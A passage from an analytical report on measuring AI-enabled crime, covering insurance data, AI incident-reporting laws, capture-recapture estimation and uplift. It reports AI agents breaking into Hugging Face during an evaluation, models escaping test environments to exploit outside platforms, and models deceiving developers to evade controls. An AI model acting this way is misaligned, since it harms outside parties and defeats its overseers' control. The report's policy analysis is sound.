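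Separate AI policies will probably add less evidence of misuse, because they mostly cover failures of the client's own AI, such as invented answers and leaked data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that regulators make insurers report how many AI policies they have sold, the premiums and the share paid out in claims. Those figures would provide a denominator for calculating rates of AI failure, but counting AI-enabled frauds would also require insurers to record, for each ordinary fraud claim, whether the offender used AI and how the insurer knows.

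## What compulsory reporting has produced

Insurers choose what to record and publish. A government can remove that choice, for insurers or anyone else who knows of an incident, by making reports compulsory. Two groups now have reporting duties relevant to AI-enabled crime: AI developers, who must report certain serious failures and misuses of their models, and organisations that suffer cyberattacks.

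Neither group has to report AI-enabled crime as such. For example, the Arup fraud of 2024, in which a fake video call cost the firm about US$26 million, would probably have triggered none of the seven duties described below, even if all of them had been in force at the time.

### What AI developers must report

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
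| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Planned for August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
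| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

These reports always concern an AI system, so the developer filing one doesn't have to state separately that AI was involved. The triggers for filing limit the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these triggers. The European definition requires harm that has already happened and excludes near misses. California's also covers one kind of event that can occur before any harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

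Article 73 applies to systems that, for example, screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It mostly doesn't cover the chatbots and voice generators that fraudsters use. Article 55 covers the models behind the major chatbots, but providers can report only the harm they learn about.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that schedule, Article 73 would yield little evidence before 2028. Even then, outsiders might not see it, because nobody has to combine or publish the reports that reach the different European bodies, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

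California's definition is narrower still. It covers deception by a model, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), and harm from a "catastrophic risk". An ordinary criminal's use of a chatbot could qualify only under the last category, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The events must also arise in certain ways, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Arup lost less than 3% of the $1 billion threshold, and people ran the fraud. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably not have qualified either, since people chose its targets and nobody reported losses on that scale.

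SB 53 has been in force for most of a year but has produced no official count. Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The office must give the legislature an annual summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

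That summary will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that developers had few incidents or failed to report them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A rising number could mean only that more companies had begun reporting. Shortly before the law took effect, a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it had studied regularly carried out incident reports, according to CalMatters (2025).

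California's count could also fall without any drop in incidents if developers reported them to the federal government instead. The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require any report to California.

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply. This is unsurprising, because an intrusion that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe meets the law's definition only if it passes the strict test for deception. No offender directed the agents, so the case isn't an AI-enabled crime in the usual sense, but the law would also not have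 covered a criminal who used AI for the same intrusion.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If most of these incidents resembled the Hugging Face case, the first annual summary could omit most of them.

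New York's law won't fill the gap. Its final version replaces an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, with California's definition. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that Illinois has a similar framework and that California still needs to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. China has required companies to report illegal content on generative AI services since 2023, but a count of illegal content is even further from a count of crimes.

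A country can make reporting compulsory without getting evidence from it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, uses separate criteria for whether reporting is compulsory and whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024.

### What victims of cyberattacks must report

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Must it state AI use? |
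|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Listed companies | A cyberattack that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The public | No |
| CIRCIA (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyberattack or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an attack, 24 for a payment | The cybersecurity agency CISA | Not under the proposed rule |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Firms with turnover above A$3 million, and some infrastructure operators | A ransom payment | 72 hours | Government agencies | No |

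The securities rule has applied since December 2023 and is the only one of the three that gives the public a record of each case. The company makes the main decision, whether an attack matters to investors, and it may have good reasons to keep quiet. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the regulator has declined to adopt separate disclosure rules for AI. A company can therefore describe an attack in full without saying whether the attackers used AI. The rule would not have required Arup to file anything, because Arup has no listed shares.

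CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, could produce far more data. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. But they don't have to report until a final rule takes effect, and CISA moved its target for publishing that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Even on that timetable, the agency would have had at most a few months of reports by December 2026.

Australia's duty to report ransom payments began on 30 May 2025. The government focused on explaining it to firms for the rest of that year, then moved to stricter enforcement in 2026. Firms previously had no general duty to report these payments, so there is no proper baseline for a before-and-after comparison. Voluntary reports can't supply one, because a jump in the count could mean only that firms now report a larger share of the payments they make.

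The Australian count could also fall while attacks increase if better backups let more firms restore their files without paying, because those firms would have no payment to report. JadePuffer, the ransomware attack that an AI agent ran in 2026, gave its victim no reliable way to pay, so an Australian victim of the same attack might have had nothing to report.

Reporting of data breaches has been compulsory for longer. American states require firms to notify people whose personal data has leaked, and many also require them to report to the state's attorney general. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring reports to attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. People who learn that a firm has leaked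 their data should be more likely to complain, so the fall probably reflects less harm.

Kesari also found a loophole in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key too. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

Banks produce the most promising compulsory record of fraud. In November 2024 the US Treasury bureau that receives their reports of suspicious payments asked them to include a standard phrase in reports of suspected deepfake fraud. A fraud like Arup's could then be recorded with its AI use noted. A count of the marked reports would still include unconfirmed suspicions, and it would mix stolen payments with other offences, such as using fake identity documents to open accounts.

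### How one company's search inflated a national count

American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes them to the police. The centre linked about 4,700 reports to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

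The centre told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while screening data collected to train its AI models. Without that information, a reader could mistake the rise in the totals for a sharp increase in offenders' use of AI. An image in a training set may be many years old and wasn't necessarily made with AI. Amazon also said it had set its filter to flag too much rather than too little, so some of the reports were probably false alarms. It didn't tell the centre where the images had come from, which left the police with little to investigate.

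The published total rose about 15-fold, but whether reports from sources other than Amazon's screening rose or fell depends on what "vast majority" means. If Amazon's screening produced 90% of a million reports, the other sources produced 100,000, about 50% more than the 2024 total. If it produced 95%, they produced 50,000, about 25% fewer than the 2024 total. Both comparisons assume that few of the 2024 reports came from this kind of screening.

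Amazon did nothing wrong by reporting what it found, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. The problem is treating the number of reports as the number of crimes. For example, the incident index in the paper on insuring AI agents includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports to the same centre, so if either company searched its old data, AI could look more dangerous in the year of the search.

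The centre could prevent much of the confusion by publishing separate totals for images made with AI, attempts to make them, and existing images found in training data. Offenders use AI to produce such images, and the number may well have grown quickly in 2025, but no one can tell from the combined total how much it grew.

### Why driverless cars are easier to count

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90%. They estimate that the cars' annual mileage more than tripled over the same period, from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

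Nobody published the exact mileage, so the researchers estimated it. For 2024 they used figures from an industry association. For 2025 they took the mileage milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up using its share of the industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49% based on miles and 68% based on crash reports.

The conclusion that the crash rate fell from 2024 to 2025 holds for both estimates of Waymo's share. If the share was 68%, the industry drove about 137 million miles in 2025 and had 7.5 crashes per million miles. If it was 49%, the industry drove about 234 million miles and had 4.4 crashes per million. The rate would have stayed at its 2024 level only if the cars had driven about 108 million miles, which is below both mileage estimates.

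The crash count is also flawed, since two companies may report the same crash. In June 2025 the regulator also raised the threshold for reporting property damage, which probably removed some minor collisions from the second total. The rate may therefore have fallen somewhat less than it appears. Mengesha and colleagues have high confidence in the crash data but only medium confidence in the overall result, because the mileage figures are less certain.

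Crime counts lack information that driverless-car companies have. A driverless-car company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it, whether or not the system was to blame. The company can check the car's records to see if the system was on, but a defrauded firm has no record of the software the offender used. The car company also knows about the journeys that ended safely, while a fraudster's failed calls usually don't appear in any statistics.

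Without a count of failed attempts, there is no good measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by dividing cases by a broad population, a denominator they call rather weak, instead of by the number of people criminals had targeted. The equivalent of miles driven in crash statistics would be the number of fraudulent calls and messages people received. Email-filtering companies can count some of the messages sent to their own customers, but no victim, police force or AI company sees all the calls and messages.

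### Whether more compulsory reporting would help

Other industries give some grounds for optimism. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power. They cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US medical regulator's main database come from manufacturers, which are legally required to report. Voluntary schemes can fail badly without industry support. When the US railway regulator copied a well-regarded aviation scheme, 23 of the country's 800 railway companies joined.

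Disclosure can also change behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts commissioned by the state's governor, says that reporting is fairly cheap because a company pays for a report only when something goes wrong. It also argues that a reporting system can reveal dangers that regulators did not think to ask about. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes a similar case on the grounds that many of the risks of advanced AI, including misuse, may appear only once people are using it.

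That advantage disappears if the trigger is too narrow, but a broad trigger creates other problems. Wei and Heim warn that a very low threshold can overwhelm an authority with useless reports, while a vague one helps companies avoid reporting. When American rules did not make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. Duplicate duties also burden companies. American companies face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies.

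Disclosure can also become less informative when there is too much of it. *Whose Risks Count?* cites studies that found companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches. The association weakened after 2011, when guidance from the securities regulator led companies to publish such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. Answers to a compulsory question about AI could likewise become less informative if lawyers advise every victim to say that AI "may have been used".

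The hardest choice is between learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine have a reason to stay silent. In a survey of healthcare workers that they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept the report out of court. The aviation scheme that the railways copied has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. It is run by NASA, which has no power to punish airlines and removes the reporters' identities.

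AI companies have recent reasons to worry about liability. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) covers a lawsuit by California's Attorney General, who also enforces SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if holding OpenAI responsible is justified, other developers will notice the lawsuit when they decide whether a borderline incident is reportable.

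Legal protection for reports can reduce this conflict without giving companies immunity for what they did. CIRCIA bars the use of reports as evidence in court and preserves attorney–client privilege, so a victim's lawyer would lose one of the main arguments for telling the authorities as little as possible. The law can't stop lawyers from discouraging written investigations, the practice that Schwarcz and colleagues described. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends European aviation law as a model for Article 73, because that law combines compulsory reports with non-punitive treatment of the people who file them.

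To protect privacy, *Beyond Predictable Paths* also suggests replacing narrative descriptions with broad standard categories that each contain enough reports. A national count of frauds could easily meet that condition, but California may struggle to because SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, and a category containing one incident could identify the company.

Wei and Heim did not weigh total costs against benefits, and they deliberately excluded security incidents, in which outsiders attack an AI system. Their findings come mainly from accidents, where the person reporting rarely has an adversary who will read the statistics. Detailed accounts of a successful fraud, however, could teach other criminals to repeat it, which strengthens the case for publishing totals but sharing methods privately.

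Severe harm is also a small part of what a reporting system could record. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. In fraud, the equivalent of a harmless incident would be a failed attempt, which most compulsory schemes exclude. Banks could report the fraudulent payments they stop as well as those they miss, though requiring every person to report every scam message would be absurd.

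Banks may also be the right place to start because victims tend to turn to the organisation they already deal with. In a European survey about faulty products, 81% of people who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A bank could ask customers the same questions as a well-designed victim survey and record whether anyone had checked the answers. But if a law made banks refund losses to deepfakes but not to human impersonators, customers would have the same reason to blame AI that firms with deepfake insurance have.

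## Combining sources to estimate what is missing

Banks, police forces, insurers and AI companies each hold an incomplete list of AI-enabled crimes. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Biologists used it to count fish in closed waters, and researchers have since used it to estimate the number of drug users, homeless people and war deaths.

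In an invented example, the police have a list of 200 voice-cloning frauds, the banks have a list of 150, and 30 frauds are on both. The police therefore know about 30 of the banks' 150 cases, or 20%. If they know about 20% of all such frauds, their 200 cases imply a total of 1,000:

total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different frauds, so an estimated 680 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. If the total were 1,000, chance alone would usually put between 21 and 39 frauds on both lists, and the estimate would range from about 770 to 1,430.

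### What can go wrong

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a fraud's chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same news stories break this assumption. Suppose newspapers cover 300 of the 1,000 frauds and two databases each record a random half of those 300. Each database then has 150 cases, about 75 of them shared, and the formula gives 150 × 150 ÷ 75 = 300, which is the number of frauds the newspapers covered rather than the total. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources, so an estimate from comparing the two would be too low for the same reason.

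The estimate can also be too high if victims who get their money back from the bank don't report the crime to the police, because the overlap will be too small.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. It uses an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a fraud is on the police list if the banks have it with the odds if they don't. In the example, 170 frauds are on the police list only and 120 on the banks' list only, so:

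total = 320 + odds ratio × (170 × 120 ÷ 30) = 320 + odds ratio × 680

If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and the estimated total is 1,000 frauds. An odds ratio of 2 raises the estimate to 1,680, and a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to 660.

Dependence biases the estimate much less when the lists together are nearly complete. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, matched a newspaper's list of people killed by the police in 2015 with official death records. They found 599 deaths on the newspaper's list only, 36 in the official records only and 487 in both, which left an estimated 44 in neither. An odds ratio of 5 would raise their estimated total only from 1,166 to about 1,340, but it would raise the total in the fraud example from 1,000 to 3,720. Lists of AI-enabled crimes are probably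 much more like those in the fraud example, because a fraud is far easier to hide than a death.

The estimate will again be too low if some frauds are more visible than others, for example if large losses tend to reach both lists and small ones neither. It also leaves out entirely any fraud that could never reach either list. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 AI-enabled crimes, people recognised the use of AI in only 1,200, so lists of recognised cases could recover at most those 1,200.

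Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the researchers fail to notice that 10 of the 30 shared frauds are on both lists, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 1,500. If they mistake different frauds for the same one, the estimate falls. Matching was difficult in *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of deaths in Yemen, because many people there share names. Crime researchers have the same difficulty when a victim is anonymous, as Arup was for the first three months. The estimate will also be too high if the lists cover different periods or kinds of crime, because some cases on one list cannot appear on the other.

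Mislabelled cases are an especially serious problem when estimating AI-enabled crime. If 50 frauds on each list didn't involve AI, and none of those appears on both lists, only 150 and 100 cases belong on the lists. The correct estimate is then 150 × 100 ÷ 30 = 500, half the original figure.

A third list lets researchers test whether two of the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. But more lists can't remove the problem completely. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) explains that every such estimate needs an assumption about how unlisted cases relate to listed ones. The data can't test this assumption, and statisticians have argued about it for nearly two centuries.

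### Ransomware in the Netherlands

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two lists of phishing websites, but the most useful precedent for AI-enabled crime concerns ransomware. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, studied attacks on Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2022. They had 434 police reports, 69 cases from the country's leading incident-response firm, and 61 from leak sites, where gangs publish data from victims who refuse to pay. After matching company names, sizes and dates, they were left with 477 different attacks. (The overlaps they print imply slightly different list sizes.)

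| Company size | Attacks found | Found on more than one list | Estimated missing (95% range) | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 57 | 19 | 81 (55–123) | 41% |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 27 | 131 (98–190) | 40% |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 12 | 2,373 (1,273–7,057) | 12% |

Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable. Only 12 of the 332 attacks were on more than one list, which is too little overlap for a reliable estimate. The 41% for large companies is the share of attacks found on any of the three lists, although their abstract describes it as the share reported to the police. The police list included 48 of the 57 attacks, or about 35% of the estimated total.

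The estimates for larger companies are less certain than the ranges in the table suggest. The preferred statistical model has no direct link between police reports and leak sites. Adding one raised the number of missing attacks to 169 for large companies and 274 for medium ones, well outside those ranges. Two standard measures of fit don't settle which model is better, because each slightly favours a different one. The link is plausible because a company that a gang has already named in public has less reason to avoid the police. However, the researchers attribute the instability to the small companies, and when they left those out, they got almost the same figures as in the table.

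They also compared their results with a national survey of businesses and concluded that the two agreed closely, but the figures don't confirm each other. The survey put the average yearly risk of a ransomware attack at 3.2% for large companies and 1.9% for medium ones, while their own estimates were 1.3% and 0.6%. They argue that the survey's figures fall within their margin of error, which they give as 2.1–4.7% for large companies. But that range matches the four-year total for missing attacks alone. Including the attacks they found and dividing by four gives large companies a yearly risk of about 1.1–1.7%, below the survey's figures for both 2021 (4.0%) and 2022 (2.3%). The lower estimate isn't necessarily wrong because, as they point out, the survey may have counted failed attacks and companies affected only through a supplier.

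Researchers can occasionally get close to a full count from the offenders' side. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced payments to DeadBolt, a ransomware strain that attacked storage devices, with what may be nearly complete coverage. Without any assumption about overlap, a list like that can show how many paying victims went to the police. Meurs and colleagues cite research finding that only 2.8–5.1% of DeadBolt's victims reported the attack. If small companies reported all ransomware that rarely, the roughly 300 police reports from them would imply about 6,000 to 11,000 attacks, not 2,700. But DeadBolt also hit private individuals, who may report less often than companies do.

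Another way to test the method is to estimate a number that is already known. Binette and Steorts took lists of possible victims of modern slavery from several countries, treated one list at a time as the whole population, and used the other lists to estimate its size. For example, one British list had 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. Across 11 such tests, the four statistical methods they tried gave estimates that were typically 16–41% too low, and their 95% ranges contained the true size 60–90% of the time. Binette and Steorts find this encouraging, but they warn that the test is too easy in one respect, because everyone in it was on at least one list and people on none may be different.

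### What it would take for AI-enabled crime

None of the three Dutch sources recorded whether the attackers used AI. To count AI-enabled attacks, researchers would need that information, and some evidence for it, for every case on every list. They would also need to match victims across the lists, but confidentiality encourages victims to report. *Ransomware Jaarbeeld 2025*, from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC), combines police reports with data from the centre and ten private firms. Because the participants share information anonymously, the centre can say only that the data "probably" covers 92 different incidents. Replacing each company's registration number with a code that is the same on every list could let researchers match cases without seeing names.

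AI companies' records would be harder to match because they identify the offender's account but often not the victim. A bank account number or cryptocurrency address that a scammer pasted into a chatbot might connect that account to a victim, since the victim's bank would have the same details.

### Separating harm from exposure

Capture-recapture estimates how many crimes took place, but it doesn't show whether AI is making crime worse. Mengesha and colleagues propose a classification method designed to assess that. It starts with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, such as "How many Americans exposed to online investment scams that use deepfakes lose money each year?"

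The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of indirect evidence and then experts' judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in harm per opportunity. A trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per opportunity are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per opportunity is falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per opportunity is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If either changes by less than about 5%, it counts as flat and the trend is unclassifiable.

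Each of the four estimates also gets an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 100 means the true number has a 95% chance of lying between 50 and 200. A computer draws many sets of random values within these limits, classifies each set and reports how often each class comes up. For driverless cars, with factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for mileage, "mitigating" came up 91% of the time.

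Crime data is much less certain than that. If losses to a type of scam rose 1.5-fold while exposure doubled, harm per opportunity would appear to have fallen by a quarter. If the four estimates (losses and exposure, before and after) are each uncertain by a factor of 1.1, the chance that harm per opportunity really fell is over 99%. If they are each uncertain by a factor of 3, the chance is about 60%.

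Comparing two periods removes only errors that stay constant, and the errors in records of AI-enabled crime often change over time, as with the security vendors' growth rates.

### Two questions without an answer

Mengesha and colleagues refused to classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. They used Verizon's data to compare the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. Breaches at financial firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in 648 of the breaches in the first year and 892 in the second. If large firms suffered the same share of those breaches in both years, and that share was at least 28%, then breaches at large firms rose.

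No source recorded which breaches involved AI either. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector did. That may be true in the broad sense, but with this assumption the data can't show any change in the use of AI. To measure exposure, they had only an estimate of how many such firms exist (about 1,500 to 2,500), not a count of attempted attacks.

Deepfake investment scams had better data on harm but still could not be classified. The investment fraud losses that victims reported to the FBI rose about 1.3-fold between 2024 and 2025, but that total includes scams without deepfakes. The AI Incident Database did not help, because its matching entries for 2025 covered somewhere between 23 and 970,166 victims. The range is this wide because some entries describe one person and others a whole campaign.

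Exposure was again harder to estimate. The available figures, such as a fourfold worldwide increase in deepfake detections between 2023 and 2024, came from detection reports that covered different years and kinds of fraud. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure is growing faster than harm, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting these scams, but they don't consider the evidence good enough to conclude this.

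These two refusals are the best support for the view that nobody can yet identify a trend in AI-enabled crime. Large financial firms are heavily regulated, and investment fraud costs the FBI's complainants more than any other crime, so both ought to be among the easier cases to measure. If the data is too poor in these cases, it is unlikely to be better for small firms or for countries without a central complaints office. More reports alone wouldn't fix this. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) warns that the lack of a denominator also threatens to undermine the new reporting laws.

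### Deciding without a trend

Governments can't always wait for better data, and a range is sometimes enough for a decision. In 2014, the British government published an estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019), by the statistician who produced the estimate by comparing lists, describes a small share of possible models that gave rather different answers. Binette and Steorts showed that a slight change to one setting in a similar model widened the range from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. But the lower end hardly moved, and a government that thought 10,000 victims justified a new law would still have thought so if there might be 30,000.

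Sun and colleagues' formula can produce such ranges without assuming that the lists are independent. If experts agree that the odds ratio in the fraud example is between 1 and 3, the total is between 1,000 and 2,360, before allowing for chance. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) extends the idea to many lists and to cases with different chances of being recorded. A police force that would set up a specialist unit for 500 frauds a year could do so without knowing the exact total. But it should first check a random sample of the listed cases, because mislabelled ones could make even the lower end of the range too high.

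The same range may be too wide to show whether fraud is rising or falling. If last year's range was 700 to 1,700, the number of frauds could have more than tripled or fallen by two-fifths. The range may therefore support a minister's claim that AI-enabled fraud is common enough to deserve more police officers, but it probably doesn't support a claim that such fraud is soaring or that last year's law has reduced it.

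### How the remedies compare

The table compares the five main ways to improve the record. The entries for delay and cost are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Step it repairs | What it leaves | Likely remaining error | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Reporting and publication | Crimes nobody noticed; AI nobody recognised | Victim counts uncertain in both directions; losses often too high | Months to a year | High, especially for rare crimes |
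| Claims records | Reporting, for insured firms | Uninsured victims, small losses, AI use | Too low | Up to a year or more | Low, if insurers agree to share |
| Compulsory reports | Reporting | Cases below the trigger; AI nobody recognised | Too low with a narrow trigger; too high if firms report every suspicion | Days for the authority, often a year or more for the public | Moderate, mostly for the firms that report |
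| Provider records | Detection and recognition of AI | Models without logs; harm outside the platform | Too low for crimes; too high if attempts count as harm | Weeks to months | Low to collect, but outsiders need access |
| List overlap | Estimates what reporting and publication lose | Cases that no list could contain | Too low if lists share sources; too high with missed matches or false labels | As long as the slowest list | Low once researchers can match cases |

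Provider records and victim surveys complement each other best, because AI companies can see that an offender used their model and victims know what they lost. If investigators traced the victims of a few hundred confirmed scam accounts, they could find out how many had suspected AI and how many had reported the fraud, which are two of the numbers missing from the FBI's count.

Banks' compulsory reports and insurers' claims are well suited to estimating overlap, since both should include the date, amount and receiving account of a stolen payment. They wouldn't help much in determining whether AI was used, because the bank and the insurer may both rely on the victim's account of the call.

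## How selective disclosure distorts estimates of uplift

Even a perfect count of AI-enabled crimes wouldn't measure uplift, which depends on a comparison:

uplift = harm done with AI ÷ harm the same offender would have done with the best alternative

An incident report can describe only the harm done with AI, so anyone judging the uplift has to estimate the harm that would have occurred without it. Suppose a fraudster steals $500,000 with AI. The uplift is a factor of 1.25 if the fraudster would otherwise have stolen $400,000 and a factor of 10 if the alternative was $50,000, but the police file would look the same in both cases.

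### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an offender causes with AI than without it, and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. This definition tends to give higher figures than comparing Claude with the offender's best alternative, because an offender who can't use Claude may be able to use another company's model.

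In one case, a French-speaking hacktivist, labelled GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic observed much of this campaign directly. It tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to a political movement.

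Anthropic's claim that such a campaign would previously have needed a team is an inference. The report describes no earlier campaign by the same person and no similar one without AI. It presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats, but it doesn't establish how skilled this hacktivist was beforehand. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress. A good programmer might have done both alone, or Claude might have done most of the work.

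Measured by the number of organisations breached, the uplift is less than a factor of 1.2 if the hacktivist would have got into 12 of the 14 without AI, but a factor of 14 if the hacktivist would have got into only one. Anthropic also says that offenders like this one processed more stolen data than anyone could handle manually, but hackers were using scripts to copy and sort databases long before they had chatbots.

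Scale is easier to estimate for a network of dating apps that a Chinese studio ran with Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. If a hired worker can send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to replace Claude. This estimates only the labour saved. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost or whether human workers would have taken less from them.

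### Twenty striking cases out of a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 offenders would each do one unit of harm without AI. With AI, 950 of them do 10% more harm and the other 50 do five times as much. The total is 950 × 1.1 + 50 × 5 = 1,295 units, so AI makes the average offender about 1.3 times as harmful.

An AI company now publishes 20 striking cases, all drawn from the 50. Each case is accurate and shows a fivefold uplift. A reader who takes them as typical will think AI has increased the harm by 400%, when it has increased it by about 30%.

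The 50 offenders still matter because they account for 200 of the 295 extra units of harm. A company that concentrates on them may be using its investigators' time well. The mistake is to assume that the other 950 gained as much.

Choosing cases by harm instead of uplift can mislead readers even more. Suppose that 50 of the 950 were experts who would have done five units of harm each without AI. A 10% gain takes them to 5.5 units each, above the 50 offenders whom AI lifted from one unit to five. A company that published the most harmful cases would choose the experts. Readers who compared them with an ordinary offender would infer a 5.5-fold uplift, five times the true figure of 1.1.

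### The offenders and models missing from the cases

Published cases can also make uplift look too small. The most capable offenders may never be caught, and Anthropic warns that people who openly state a harmful purpose often aren't very sophisticated. In one of its biology cases, a researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic noticed this, but a more careful user might never have given Claude the details.

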